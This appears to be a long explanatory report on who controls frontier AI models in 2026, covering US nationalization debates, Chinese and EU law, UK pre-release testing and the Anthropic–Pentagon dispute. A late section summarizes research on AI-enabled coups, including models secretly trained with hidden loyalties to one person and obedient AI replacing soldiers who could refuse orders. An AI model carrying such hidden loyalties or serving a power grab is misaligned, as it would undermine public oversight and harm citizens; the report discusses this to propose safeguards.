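Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay collection *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would start a project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought startups could not protect their model weights from Chinese intelligence, and that AI far more capable than people would need a military-style chain of command. He thought the leading developers and cloud companies might agree to a joint venture with the government, which he did not expect to buy them outright. He expected a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

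In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. In March 2026 Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project," according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

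The Trump administration has come closest to state ownership of frontier AI with the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an order comparing it to the Manhattan Project. The mission connects the Department of Energy's laboratories, data and supercomputers with private AI companies, but leaves those companies to build their own frontier models. Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that the government would become more involved. His prediction of a single project could still come true, but so far officials have dealt with several competing developers.

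A joint project would leave open the question debated in 1946, whether civilians or the military should be in control. Aschenbrenner's chain of command ends with the president, but either a civilian commission or a Pentagon office could report to the president. The Pentagon would probably prioritize lawful military use, while a commission like McMahon's could prioritize civilian research.

### Full nationalization

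In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". He points to researchers at the companies who put the chance of human extinction above 10 percent. He writes that outsiders cannot tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to raise share prices, because they cannot see into the laboratories. This is a good argument for inspection, but it supports public ownership only if an inspector with legal powers could not find out the same things.

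Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a more detailed proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). If the two companies fail financially, the government would turn their research arms into national laboratories and run their computing as a utility, like water or electricity. Staff pay would be in line with the civil service. The government could buy the failed companies cheaply, and would rescue services that many people use.

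Anthropic has not met the proposal's condition, and three months later it went public in the largest share sale in history. The proposal could return in a downturn, but a government that waits for bankruptcy would also have to wait to control the models.

### The objections of Sacks and Thierer

In June, David Sacks opposed government stakes. Ma reports that he warned of a "corporate-government fusion" and of a central government AI with "totalistic power" over information, which officials could use to monitor Americans and enforce approved opinions. Senator Sanders's supporters can reply that his commission would be independent. That independence is weaker if a president can dismiss the commissioners at will, and in recent years the Supreme Court has tended to side with presidents on that question.

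Sacks's warning also applies to control without ownership. An official who approves a model's customers or demands changes before its release can influence its output even if the government owns no shares in the developer. Yet Sacks later defended the export order that ended public access to Fable 5.

Adam Thierer objects to nationalizing AI mainly on economic grounds. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguishes "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, from "soft" nationalization, in which he includes equity stakes and profit-sharing. He rejects both, arguing that markets discover which ideas work, while a government owner would have to choose which firms and technical methods to support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

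This objection is strong against a single national project, which would stop developers from trying rival methods at their own expense. It is weaker against a 5 percent stake with no votes, which leaves every technical decision to the company. The nuclear record is mixed. Under public ownership, the Navy and its contractors designed and launched a nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, in a few years. But no company could build a commercial power reactor until the law changed in 1954.

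Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) responds to the complaint that public ownership would be unfair to investors. It argues that executives can hardly object to partial nationalization if they are right that AI will take away many people's livelihoods. This argument helps justify sharing the profits, but it does not address Thierer's doubt that officials would run the companies well.

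### What a purchase would involve

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading, 17 percent above the offer price (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). That valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). Buyers usually have to offer more than the market price, and at a 30 percent premium a government would pay about $1.7 trillion. By comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money.

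Congress could instead pass a law to take the company and pay its market value. When setting that value, courts ignore a fall in price caused by the plan to take the property. But if export orders or lost contracts had already driven the shares down, the owners and the government would probably spend years arguing about whether those measures were part of the plan.

Buying shares on the stock market might not bring control. Singh (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, notes that the offering left public investors without control. The article puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at nearly $901 billion. The company gets computing power in return and can pay for it partly from revenue, so these commitments are not all immediate debts. Still, a government that bought the company would take over its contracts. If it bought only the weights, it would need other computers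 to serve customers and train the next model.

Some of the suppliers are also shareholders. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, names Google, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC among the main investors in the offering. The government would have to compensate them as owners and then keep buying computing power or chips from them.

The Supreme Court held in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931) that citizens of friendly countries have the same Fifth Amendment right to compensation as U.S. citizens. Japan's SoftBank has a large holding in OpenAI, so a government takeover on poor terms would also become a dispute with an ally. If Congress copied the 1954 Act's ban on foreign-dominated owners, it could limit such investors to minority stakes without buying them out.

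A government that bought an AI developer might struggle to keep its staff. Anthropic's employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). If the government bought the rest of their shares, many of them would be paid at once and lose a financial reason to stay. Schneier and Sanders accept that researchers who dislike civil-service pay may leave. Under the 1946 model, a contractor could run the government-owned laboratory. This would probably keep more of the researchers, since the contractor could offer salaries closer to those of private competitors.

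### Where the nuclear analogy holds

In 1946 the US government could control bombs by owning the plutonium and enriched uranium they needed. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI is advanced chips. But many of the factories that make these chips are in Taiwan, and buying OpenAI or Anthropic would not give the government any of those factories. Export rules and chip policy affect the supply of these scarce chips more directly than owning a developer would.

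The government was also the bomb's only customer, so public ownership disrupted no existing market. A public owner of Claude or ChatGPT would have to serve law firms, students and foreign companies, and decide which requests to refuse. The First Amendment would restrict those decisions in ways it does not restrict the decisions of a private company. If a government chatbot helped one party's supporters write campaign leaflets but not the other's, the supporters it refused would have a strong First Amendment case.

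A government that owned a frontier developer would also have to replace the money private investors now supply. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its infrastructure commitments alone equal about four and a half years of all federal research spending, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion a year.

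Because AI is already in commercial use, the 1954 Act, which let private companies own a dangerous technology under public license, is a closer precedent than the 1946 Act. But Congress was then trying to start a civilian nuclear industry that barely existed. Lawmakers licensing AI would be imposing rules on products that more than a billion people already use, and the companies that own those products would fight hard over the terms.

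The atomic energy analogy is weakest on copying, because a thief needs only computers to use stolen model weights, not the nuclear industry required to build a bomb from a stolen design. Public ownership could bring stricter security, as Aschenbrenner hopes, although Soviet spies got bomb designs out of Los Alamos under Army guard. It would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded, or the Chinese developers who publish most of the best ones.

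## How control is divided in China, Europe and allied countries

Private companies build most of China's frontier models too. The founder of a hedge fund controls DeepSeek, and Moonshot has raised money from investors such as Alibaba. The Chinese state can direct these companies without owning them, through published law and informal pressure. Outsiders know about the informal pressure mostly from press reports.

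### Chinese law and reported pressure

Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the Chinese public an AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes general chatbots. A technical standard requires these chatbots to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden requests, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, and no more than 5 percent of a sample of acceptable ones. The Chinese regulator sets these refusal rates for services the public uses, unlike the Pentagon, which wanted low refusal rates for its own use.

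China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work in accordance with the law and to keep secret what they learn about it. People may report officials who exceed their powers, but the law provides no procedure for contesting a request before complying. American law also compels communications companies to help with foreign intelligence, though they can challenge an order before a special court, as Yahoo did unsuccessfully in 2008.

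Rules from 2021 also give the state early knowledge of software flaws. Makers of network products must report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers may not pass an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organization except the product's maker. Anthropic's Project Glasswing shares the company's hacking model with defenders. A Chinese developer therefore could not run a similar program in which foreign partners shared their findings freely.

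The Chinese military buys AI through tenders, many of them public. Researchers at Georgetown University studied award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that most organizations with at least two AI awards were not traditional arms makers, although state defense groups won the most contracts. Reporters have also found tenders for DeepSeek's models, but these don't prove that DeepSeek took part, because any contractor can download the weights.

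The evidence on travel limits is weaker. Chinese law lets authorities stop citizens from leaving if their departure might endanger national security, but no published rule specifically targets AI staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026) says executives of the startup Manus reportedly faced exit restrictions while regulators examined its sale.

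### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that can write software or do market research with little supervision. The company began in China, moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta announced in December that it was buying the company, and said Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its services in China.

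On April 27, 2026, China's main planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement gave no reasons, as Chan, Leung and Chan reported in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law". According to MLex's *China's block of Meta-Manus deal underscores higher bar for cross-border tech deals* (2026), this appears to be the first disclosed case since China's investment review rules took effect in 2021 in which the country both blocked a deal and ordered the parties to undo it.

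Meta complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On August 11 Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some data created since December 29, the day Meta acquired it.

The planning agency did not explain how China's foreign investment rules applied to a company with a Singaporean parent. Manus grew out of older firms registered in Beijing, which may have been the legal link. Meta could not appeal, because Chinese law makes security review decisions final. Meta also had commercial reasons to comply, because Chinese advertisers bring it billions of dollars a year.

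### Published weights and control at home

Chinese developers publish weights that anyone abroad can copy, even though their government tightly controls what chatbots say at home. Both are possible because the government's registration rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company that runs a published model for Chinese users must register its service and filter the answers, but a company in Brazil that downloads the same model does not have to.

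Foreign users can undo the censorship built into a published Chinese model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The Chinese government may accept this loss of control because published models attract foreign users without Chinese companies having to use scarce chips to serve them.

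China could still stop future releases by adding model weights to its list of restricted technology exports. It added personalized recommendation algorithms to that list in 2020, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's American business.

### Can a Chinese company refuse?

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a license that forbade military use "in any way", a broader restriction than Anthropic's two exceptions. There is no known case of DeepSeek enforcing this ban against the Chinese military. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 under a standard license with no such ban.

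The ride-hailing company Didi shows the risk of ignoring official advice. It sold shares in New York in June 2021, although regulators had reportedly suggested it wait. Within days, they opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi later left the New York exchange and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

Chinese companies can probably delay, bargain and decline to volunteer, but none is publicly known to have refused a formal security demand and won. This is weaker evidence than it would be in the United States, because Chinese companies must keep intelligence requests secret and the press cannot report freely on disputes. Chinese courts do not hear challenges to acts of state in defense, so a Chinese company in Anthropic's position would have had much less chance of getting a judge to examine the government's motives.

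### The European Union

The EU regulates models mainly as products on its market. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to open-weight models above the threshold.

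The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue at its November rate for a full year, its maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

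The Act does not give the Commission a general right to approve a model before its release. It also does not cover AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A developer that sells a model for these purposes and also sells it to banks must still meet its duties under the Act for the civilian product.

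### A dispute like Anthropic's in Europe

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not take the same form in the EU as a whole, because the Commission regulates models but has no army, and national ministries buy their own military software. No European official could order every public agency in the 27 countries to drop a supplier, as Trump ordered US federal agencies to do in February.

A national defense ministry could have much the same dispute with a developer. Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026) reports that France's armed forces have a three-year framework agreement with Mistral, the leading European developer, and that the agreement includes models on the military's own premises. If Mistral forbade a lawful use, it would probably be no more able to enforce the ban than Anthropic is on a classified network.

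The French government could also make threats similar to both of Hegseth's. The EU's 2009 directive on defense procurement lets a buyer exclude a supplier it considers too unreliable for the country's security, even on the basis of secret evidence. A 2023 French law lets the government requisition goods and services when it faces a serious threat, and lets it make defense suppliers fill its orders first. The AI Act would not protect the developer, because it excludes military uses.

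Anthropic worried that American agencies can buy personal data without a warrant. European data protection law restricts what brokers may sell, even to intelligence agencies, so a vendor there would have less need for its own ban on surveillance. France would also be reluctant to blacklist Mistral, since the likely replacements are the American companies France wants to depend on less.

### The United Kingdom

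Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release only if developers agree to provide them. In April 2026, it found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving the institute access, although it gave access to comparable American bodies. Anthropic did not publicly explain why. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, so the omission could have been an isolated decision. On September 25, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would share its next models.

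In October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but had since dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). Even if Anthropic had its own reasons in September, the episode showed that Britain's early access depended on the US government's consent as well as the companies'.

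Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. Britain could require testing for models sold there, but a developer could launch late in Britain or not at all, and the US government could ask the developer not to comply. The EU has the legal power to evaluate models, which Britain lacks, but the Commission can use it only once a model is on the market. The British institute has often seen models before release.

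On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he wants countries to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
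- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The government's Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

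Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Both are G20 members and can decline to sign. None of the guardrails addresses military use or limits a government's power to cut off its allies, a problem Britain faced in June.

### Allies lose two models

On June 12, the US export order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 everywhere. The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The European Commission said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*.

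Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

Some politicians took the order as an attack on Europe. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was unconvinced because Americans lost access to the models too, and thought officials had probably used the only legal tool immediately available. The practical harm was also smaller than some reactions suggested, since the public had been able to use Fable for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working.

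The loss to cyber defense was more serious. The EU and Anthropic had agreed in early June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would get Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. An American official said the model had to stay locked down until the US government had strengthened its own defenses, Axios reported in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). That gave American networks priority over allied ones. ENISA did not start testing Mythos 5 until September, after Anthropic had released its successor, so ending the export order did not by itself restore equal access.

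A government without a frontier developer can get a model in several ways.

| Source of the model | Who can interrupt the supply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign developer's servers | The developer, its cloud company or its government | Access can end within hours |
| A closed model installed on the government's computers | Nobody at once, but the developer can stop updates | The developer must agree to deliver a copy |
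| Published weights | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | The model is usually months behind and may hide unwanted behavior |
| A domestic developer | Foreign suppliers of chips and cloud services | High cost and, so far, weaker models |

### Spending on domestic models

France acted fastest. On June 16 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €655 million of additional public investment in AI. He said France should not depend on partners "capable of turning off the access tap", according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026). The government also began extending an assistant based on Mistral's models to a million civil servants, after a trial with 10,000. France's domestic intelligence agency decided to replace the American data company Palantir with the French firm ChapsVision.

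Lecornu spoke four days after the American order and a day before a major technology fair in Paris, so officials had probably prepared much of the announcement before the order. The sum is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's infrastructure commitments in November. It can pay for research, some computing power and public services, but it cannot finance a rival to the leading American models.

On June 3, before the cutoff, the Commission proposed the EU's larger plan, a set of laws on chips, cloud computing and AI with a target of €422 billion in total investment over ten years. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from, and that only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Britain already had a £500 million fund for domestic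 AI developers.

A national developer may not make a country fully independent either. A member of the French parliament pointed out in a written question that Mistral's main investors are not European and that the government had not disclosed where it would host the civil servants' assistant (Assemblée nationale). A foreign cloud company could switch off a model hosted on its servers, although foreign investors couldn't switch off one on a French server. The United States and China together control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that Nolan cites.

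European experts disagree about what to do, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Some want a huge joint investment in European models, while others think Europe cannot catch up and should secure access to foreign models through contracts and trade policy. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that smaller, more efficient models would be a better investment if they are only slightly less capable. Such models would suit routine government work but are less suitable for finding software flaws, because a defender with the second-best model may miss flaws that an attacker with the best one finds.

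A contract with a developer would not have helped in June, because the American order overrode Anthropic's promises to its customers. Allies would need a commitment from the US government. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes before they lead to a cutoff. It argues that allies have leverage because the chip industry depends on suppliers in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Withholding such supplies would take months or years to hurt American developers, whereas Washington cut off its allies in an evening.

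## Arguments over who should decide

Laws, contracts and supply chains determine who can control a frontier model. People disagree about who should, and in 2026 they often confused the question of whether a vendor may refuse to sell its model with the question of whether it may decide how a customer uses the model after a sale.

### Refusing a sale and governing use

Almost everyone in the American debate accepts that a vendor may refuse to sell. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sided with the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, but agreed that a company may criticize the government and "decline its business". Thayer objected to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, wrote that Anthropic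 could keep its limits and the Pentagon could find another vendor. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the solution was to cancel the contract, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was unusual because it would have removed the right to refuse.

The question about use is harder, because a vendor can govern use in several ways. Suppose a fire service wants to rent helicopters. The owner can refuse, rent them under a clause that forbids flying in fog, or keep a manager on the radio who approves each flight. Only the manager's approval would put the owner in command of the firefighting. The fog clause also restricts the fire service, but the service knows about it and agrees to it before renting.

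Anthropic's two bans resembled the fog clause, but Under Secretary Michael treated them more like the manager on the radio because the company had offered to take calls about exceptions. Trump went further in his February 27 post, complaining that Anthropic was forcing the military to obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", as quoted in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). But the government accepts private terms whenever it leases an office, and people don't think the lease replaces the Constitution.

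The distinction matters less when the customer cannot switch suppliers. If only one company in the region rents helicopters, the fire service has to accept whatever terms it sets. A military that has built its planning around one model is in a similar position until it can install another.

### Military command and elected government

Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic", arguing that voters can remove a president but not its chief executive, Dario Amodei. As quoted in Lawfare, a website on national security law, he said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, and that no company may "dictate a new set of policies" beyond that. Thayer likewise wants the people most accountable to Americans to set the terms of war.

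The argument also has a practical side. If an operation uses models from several vendors, each with its own rules, an officer planning a rescue may have to remember at which point each tool will stop. The America First Policy Institute told the D.C. Circuit that a vendor's power to withhold or restrict its product creates a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. The court later took much the same view.

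To challenge Anthropic's supporters, Rozenshtein also imagines a president of either party in 2029 who uses xAI's models and finds that the company refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many people who supported Anthropic in February would want that president to be free to drop xAI.

Michael's argument is weakest where Congress has passed no law. Congress has not settled whether the Pentagon may use a frontier model to analyze purchased location data on millions of Americans. Officials would therefore decide that themselves, probably in secret, and voters cannot punish a decision they never hear about. Even judges can struggle to find out what agencies do. In a court brief, the free speech group FIRE (2026) and four other organizations recall that a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees some surveillance programs, had difficulty getting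 full accounts of those programs.

Officials can reply that somebody must decide when the law doesn't settle a question, and that a president's appointee has a better claim to do so than a company's chief executive. This argument is convincing for decisions about a particular operation, but less so as an objection to a limit in a contract, because an elected government that dislikes the limit can decline to sign.

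On the night before the Pentagon's deadline, Michael wrote that Amodei wanted "to try to personally control the US Military". Amodei had offered that day to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which seems inconsistent with Michael's claim.

### Conscience and technical knowledge

Companies defend refusal partly on grounds of conscience. In their brief, FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress (a technology industry coalition) and an association of First Amendment lawyers compared an order to remove Claude's safeguards to telling a newspaper what to print. The argument from conscience does not depend on whether judges accept that comparison, because an engineer who thinks a weapon will kill the wrong people has good reason not to build it.

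Developers also claim to know best where their products fail. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a sworn statement that today's AI systems cannot reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare and that "errors could have grave consequences". According to the brief, such warfare might involve Claude reading the intelligence, picking the targets, choosing the weapons and launching the strikes with no person in between.

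But a military can listen to such a warning and still accept the risk, as air forces do when they fly experimental aircraft. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance depends much less on technical knowledge. The main question there is how much privacy Americans should have, and engineers have no special authority on that.

In response, FIRE and its partners cite a Senate committee's 1976 finding that surveillance had often been carried out "by illegal or improper means". They also warn that an agency could use a model to find social media posts that criticize the government and identify anonymous posters. This is good evidence that officials need a check, but it does not show that a vendor should provide it.

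Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This private decision had consequences for foreign policy, yet few American officials would call it undemocratic. Some of the anger at Anthropic in February was probably about which customer it had refused.

The TechNet brief, from a group of trade associations, argued that technology companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk if an agency can turn a disagreement over contract terms into a security finding. The largest developers do not seem to have been deterred, since seven companies signed agreements with the Pentagon in May. Smaller suppliers may be more cautious, because they could not afford to fight two lawsuits at once as Anthropic did.

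### Rules from Congress

Rozenshtein doubts that Anthropic's refusal can achieve its purpose. If one company insists on limits, the government can buy a model without them from another. A statute would bind every supplier and survive a change of president, so the rules would no longer depend on one chief executive's ethics or one defense secretary's politics. Congress could decide which AI systems the military may buy, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the Pentagon has to disclose about their use.

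*Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) also calls on Congress to act. A Lawfare article calls the current system "regulation by contract" and argues that procurement law was never designed to settle such questions. Michael's own argument also supports action by Congress, because agencies can carry out Congress's wishes on military AI only if Congress states them.

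Congress is slow, however, and developers replace their models every few months. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) describes safeguards for military AI that members of Congress proposed in 2026, but proposals are not binding. Rozenshtein can answer that Congress passes a defense bill every year and could use it to revise the rules. Some rules would also still make sense as models change, such as requiring agencies to get a warrant before searching purchased location data.

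Congress might also permit what Anthropic refuses to do. In his essay on the Defense Production Act, Rozenshtein suggests that if Congress had set guidelines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and Hegseth would never have made his threat. That is plausible if the guidelines were strict. If a law had expressly allowed agencies to analyze Americans' data in bulk, Anthropic would have had the same objection and could still have declined the sale, but its public case would have been weaker.

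*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the executive branch get congressional approval before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Today an agency can usually use AI in these functions unless a law forbids it. Under the proposal it would have to wait for approval, so a deadlocked Congress could hold up useful systems along with dangerous ones.

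### Secret discretion and state control

Without a statute, officials decide case by case. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, fears that unpublished rules invite favoritism, for instance toward a company in which the president's family has invested. If officials delayed a competitor's model, outsiders would not know whether the reason was a real danger. The Center also fears that officials could secretly require a developer to change its model's answers about politics before releasing it. These cases are hypothetical, but the Center cites as support the administration's order against "woke AI" and the administration's treatment of critics.

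The Center objects more to the secrecy and lack of court review than to the power itself, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Officials could reasonably argue that the tests should be classified because detailed results would help attackers, and that the government should act first in a crisis because there is no time for hearings. Neither argument rules out publishing the government's criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, as it does for satellite licenses. Developers are open to a similar complaint, as Anthropic was when it chose the first users of Mythos.

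Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks better procedures would not be enough if officials still directed the industry. He writes that every major technological revolution has led to calls for political control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth, and that such control threatens speech and freedom as well as innovation. The danger to speech is greater for AI than for steel or railroads, because people use AI to read, write and look things up. Customers who dislike one company's answers can also switch to another company far more easily than they can switch governments.

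Competition protects customers better than it protects everyone else. A criminal may want a model that can break into hospital computers, and the hospital has no say in the purchase. Thierer accepts generally applicable regulations, which could address this problem. He and the Center for American Progress also both object to officials making private deals with individual companies, so they disagree less than their politics would suggest.

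### Obedient AI and concentrated power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought raise a different danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders, civil servants to run the offices, and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of them refuse, the ruler loses control.

In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. The country's Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively, whereas a force of obedient machines would have cleared the building.

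Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person and wait for others to install it. Or a small group could keep the most capable model to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else relied on weaker ones.

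This is another reason to ban fully autonomous weapons. Amodei mainly argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough. That argument will become less persuasive as models improve, while the argument about power will become more persuasive, because a reliable robot army would be more useful for a coup than an erratic one. The possibility of a coup also makes the Pentagon's interest in "minimal refusal rates" look riskier. A human officer has a duty to disobey a clearly unlawful order, but a model trained to refuse as little as possible might obey it.

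People still make up most of every army, so the danger of losing soldiers who can refuse orders lies mainly in the future. Human refusal is also an unreliable safeguard. Chinese soldiers fired on crowds in Beijing in 1989, and a model with firm rules against killing protesters might have been harder to command. But whoever writes those rules would gain some of the power that soldiers now have to refuse orders.

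At present, that person usually works for an AI company. The head of a developer could have a hidden loyalty trained into a model before the military buys it, and the military's tests might not find it. He could also keep his best model for internal use. Reuters reported that Elon Musk had Starlink coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which, if true, shows how much a company head can do with even an ordinary communications service.

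Employees can restrain a company head, as Google's did when they protested against Project Maven in 2018. But a company that lets AI do most of its research needs fewer employees, and those who remain have less power to stop a project by resigning. Davidson and his coauthors worry about the same loss of restraint in armies. Transferring control from officials to executives would therefore move the danger to companies.

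*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes limits on both developers and governments. Developers should train models not to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and secure them against the company's own senior executives. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to seize power. Using several suppliers would also reduce the dependence on one vendor that the Pentagon complained about. The paper advises against a single national AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

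### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Polls show more support for letting companies limit military use of their AI than for giving the military unrestricted access, but little trust in companies or the government. The main polls are Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), and a Pew Research Center survey (2026) whose totals The Next Web (2026) reported.

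| Poll | Sample | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, February 25 | 1,976 adults | May AI companies restrict uses, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | May restrict: 53%; full access: 29% |
| Change Research, March 8–12 | 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if an AI company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes? | Company decides: 42%; compromise: 23%; military may use it anyway: 17% |
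| Pew Research Center, February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | How confident are you in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly? | Little or no confidence in government: 67%; in companies: 59% |
| Fox News, June 12–15 | 1,002 registered voters | Which is the greater threat to the country's future? | Big Tech: 52%; big government: 47% |

Poll results vary with the wording of the question. Morning Consult mentioned surveillance and autonomous weapons and offered no middle option, and 53 percent chose limits set by companies. Change Research offered a compromise option, and support for both sides was lower. When it then described the dispute and named Hegseth, 47 percent of voters sided with Anthropic and 31 percent with him.

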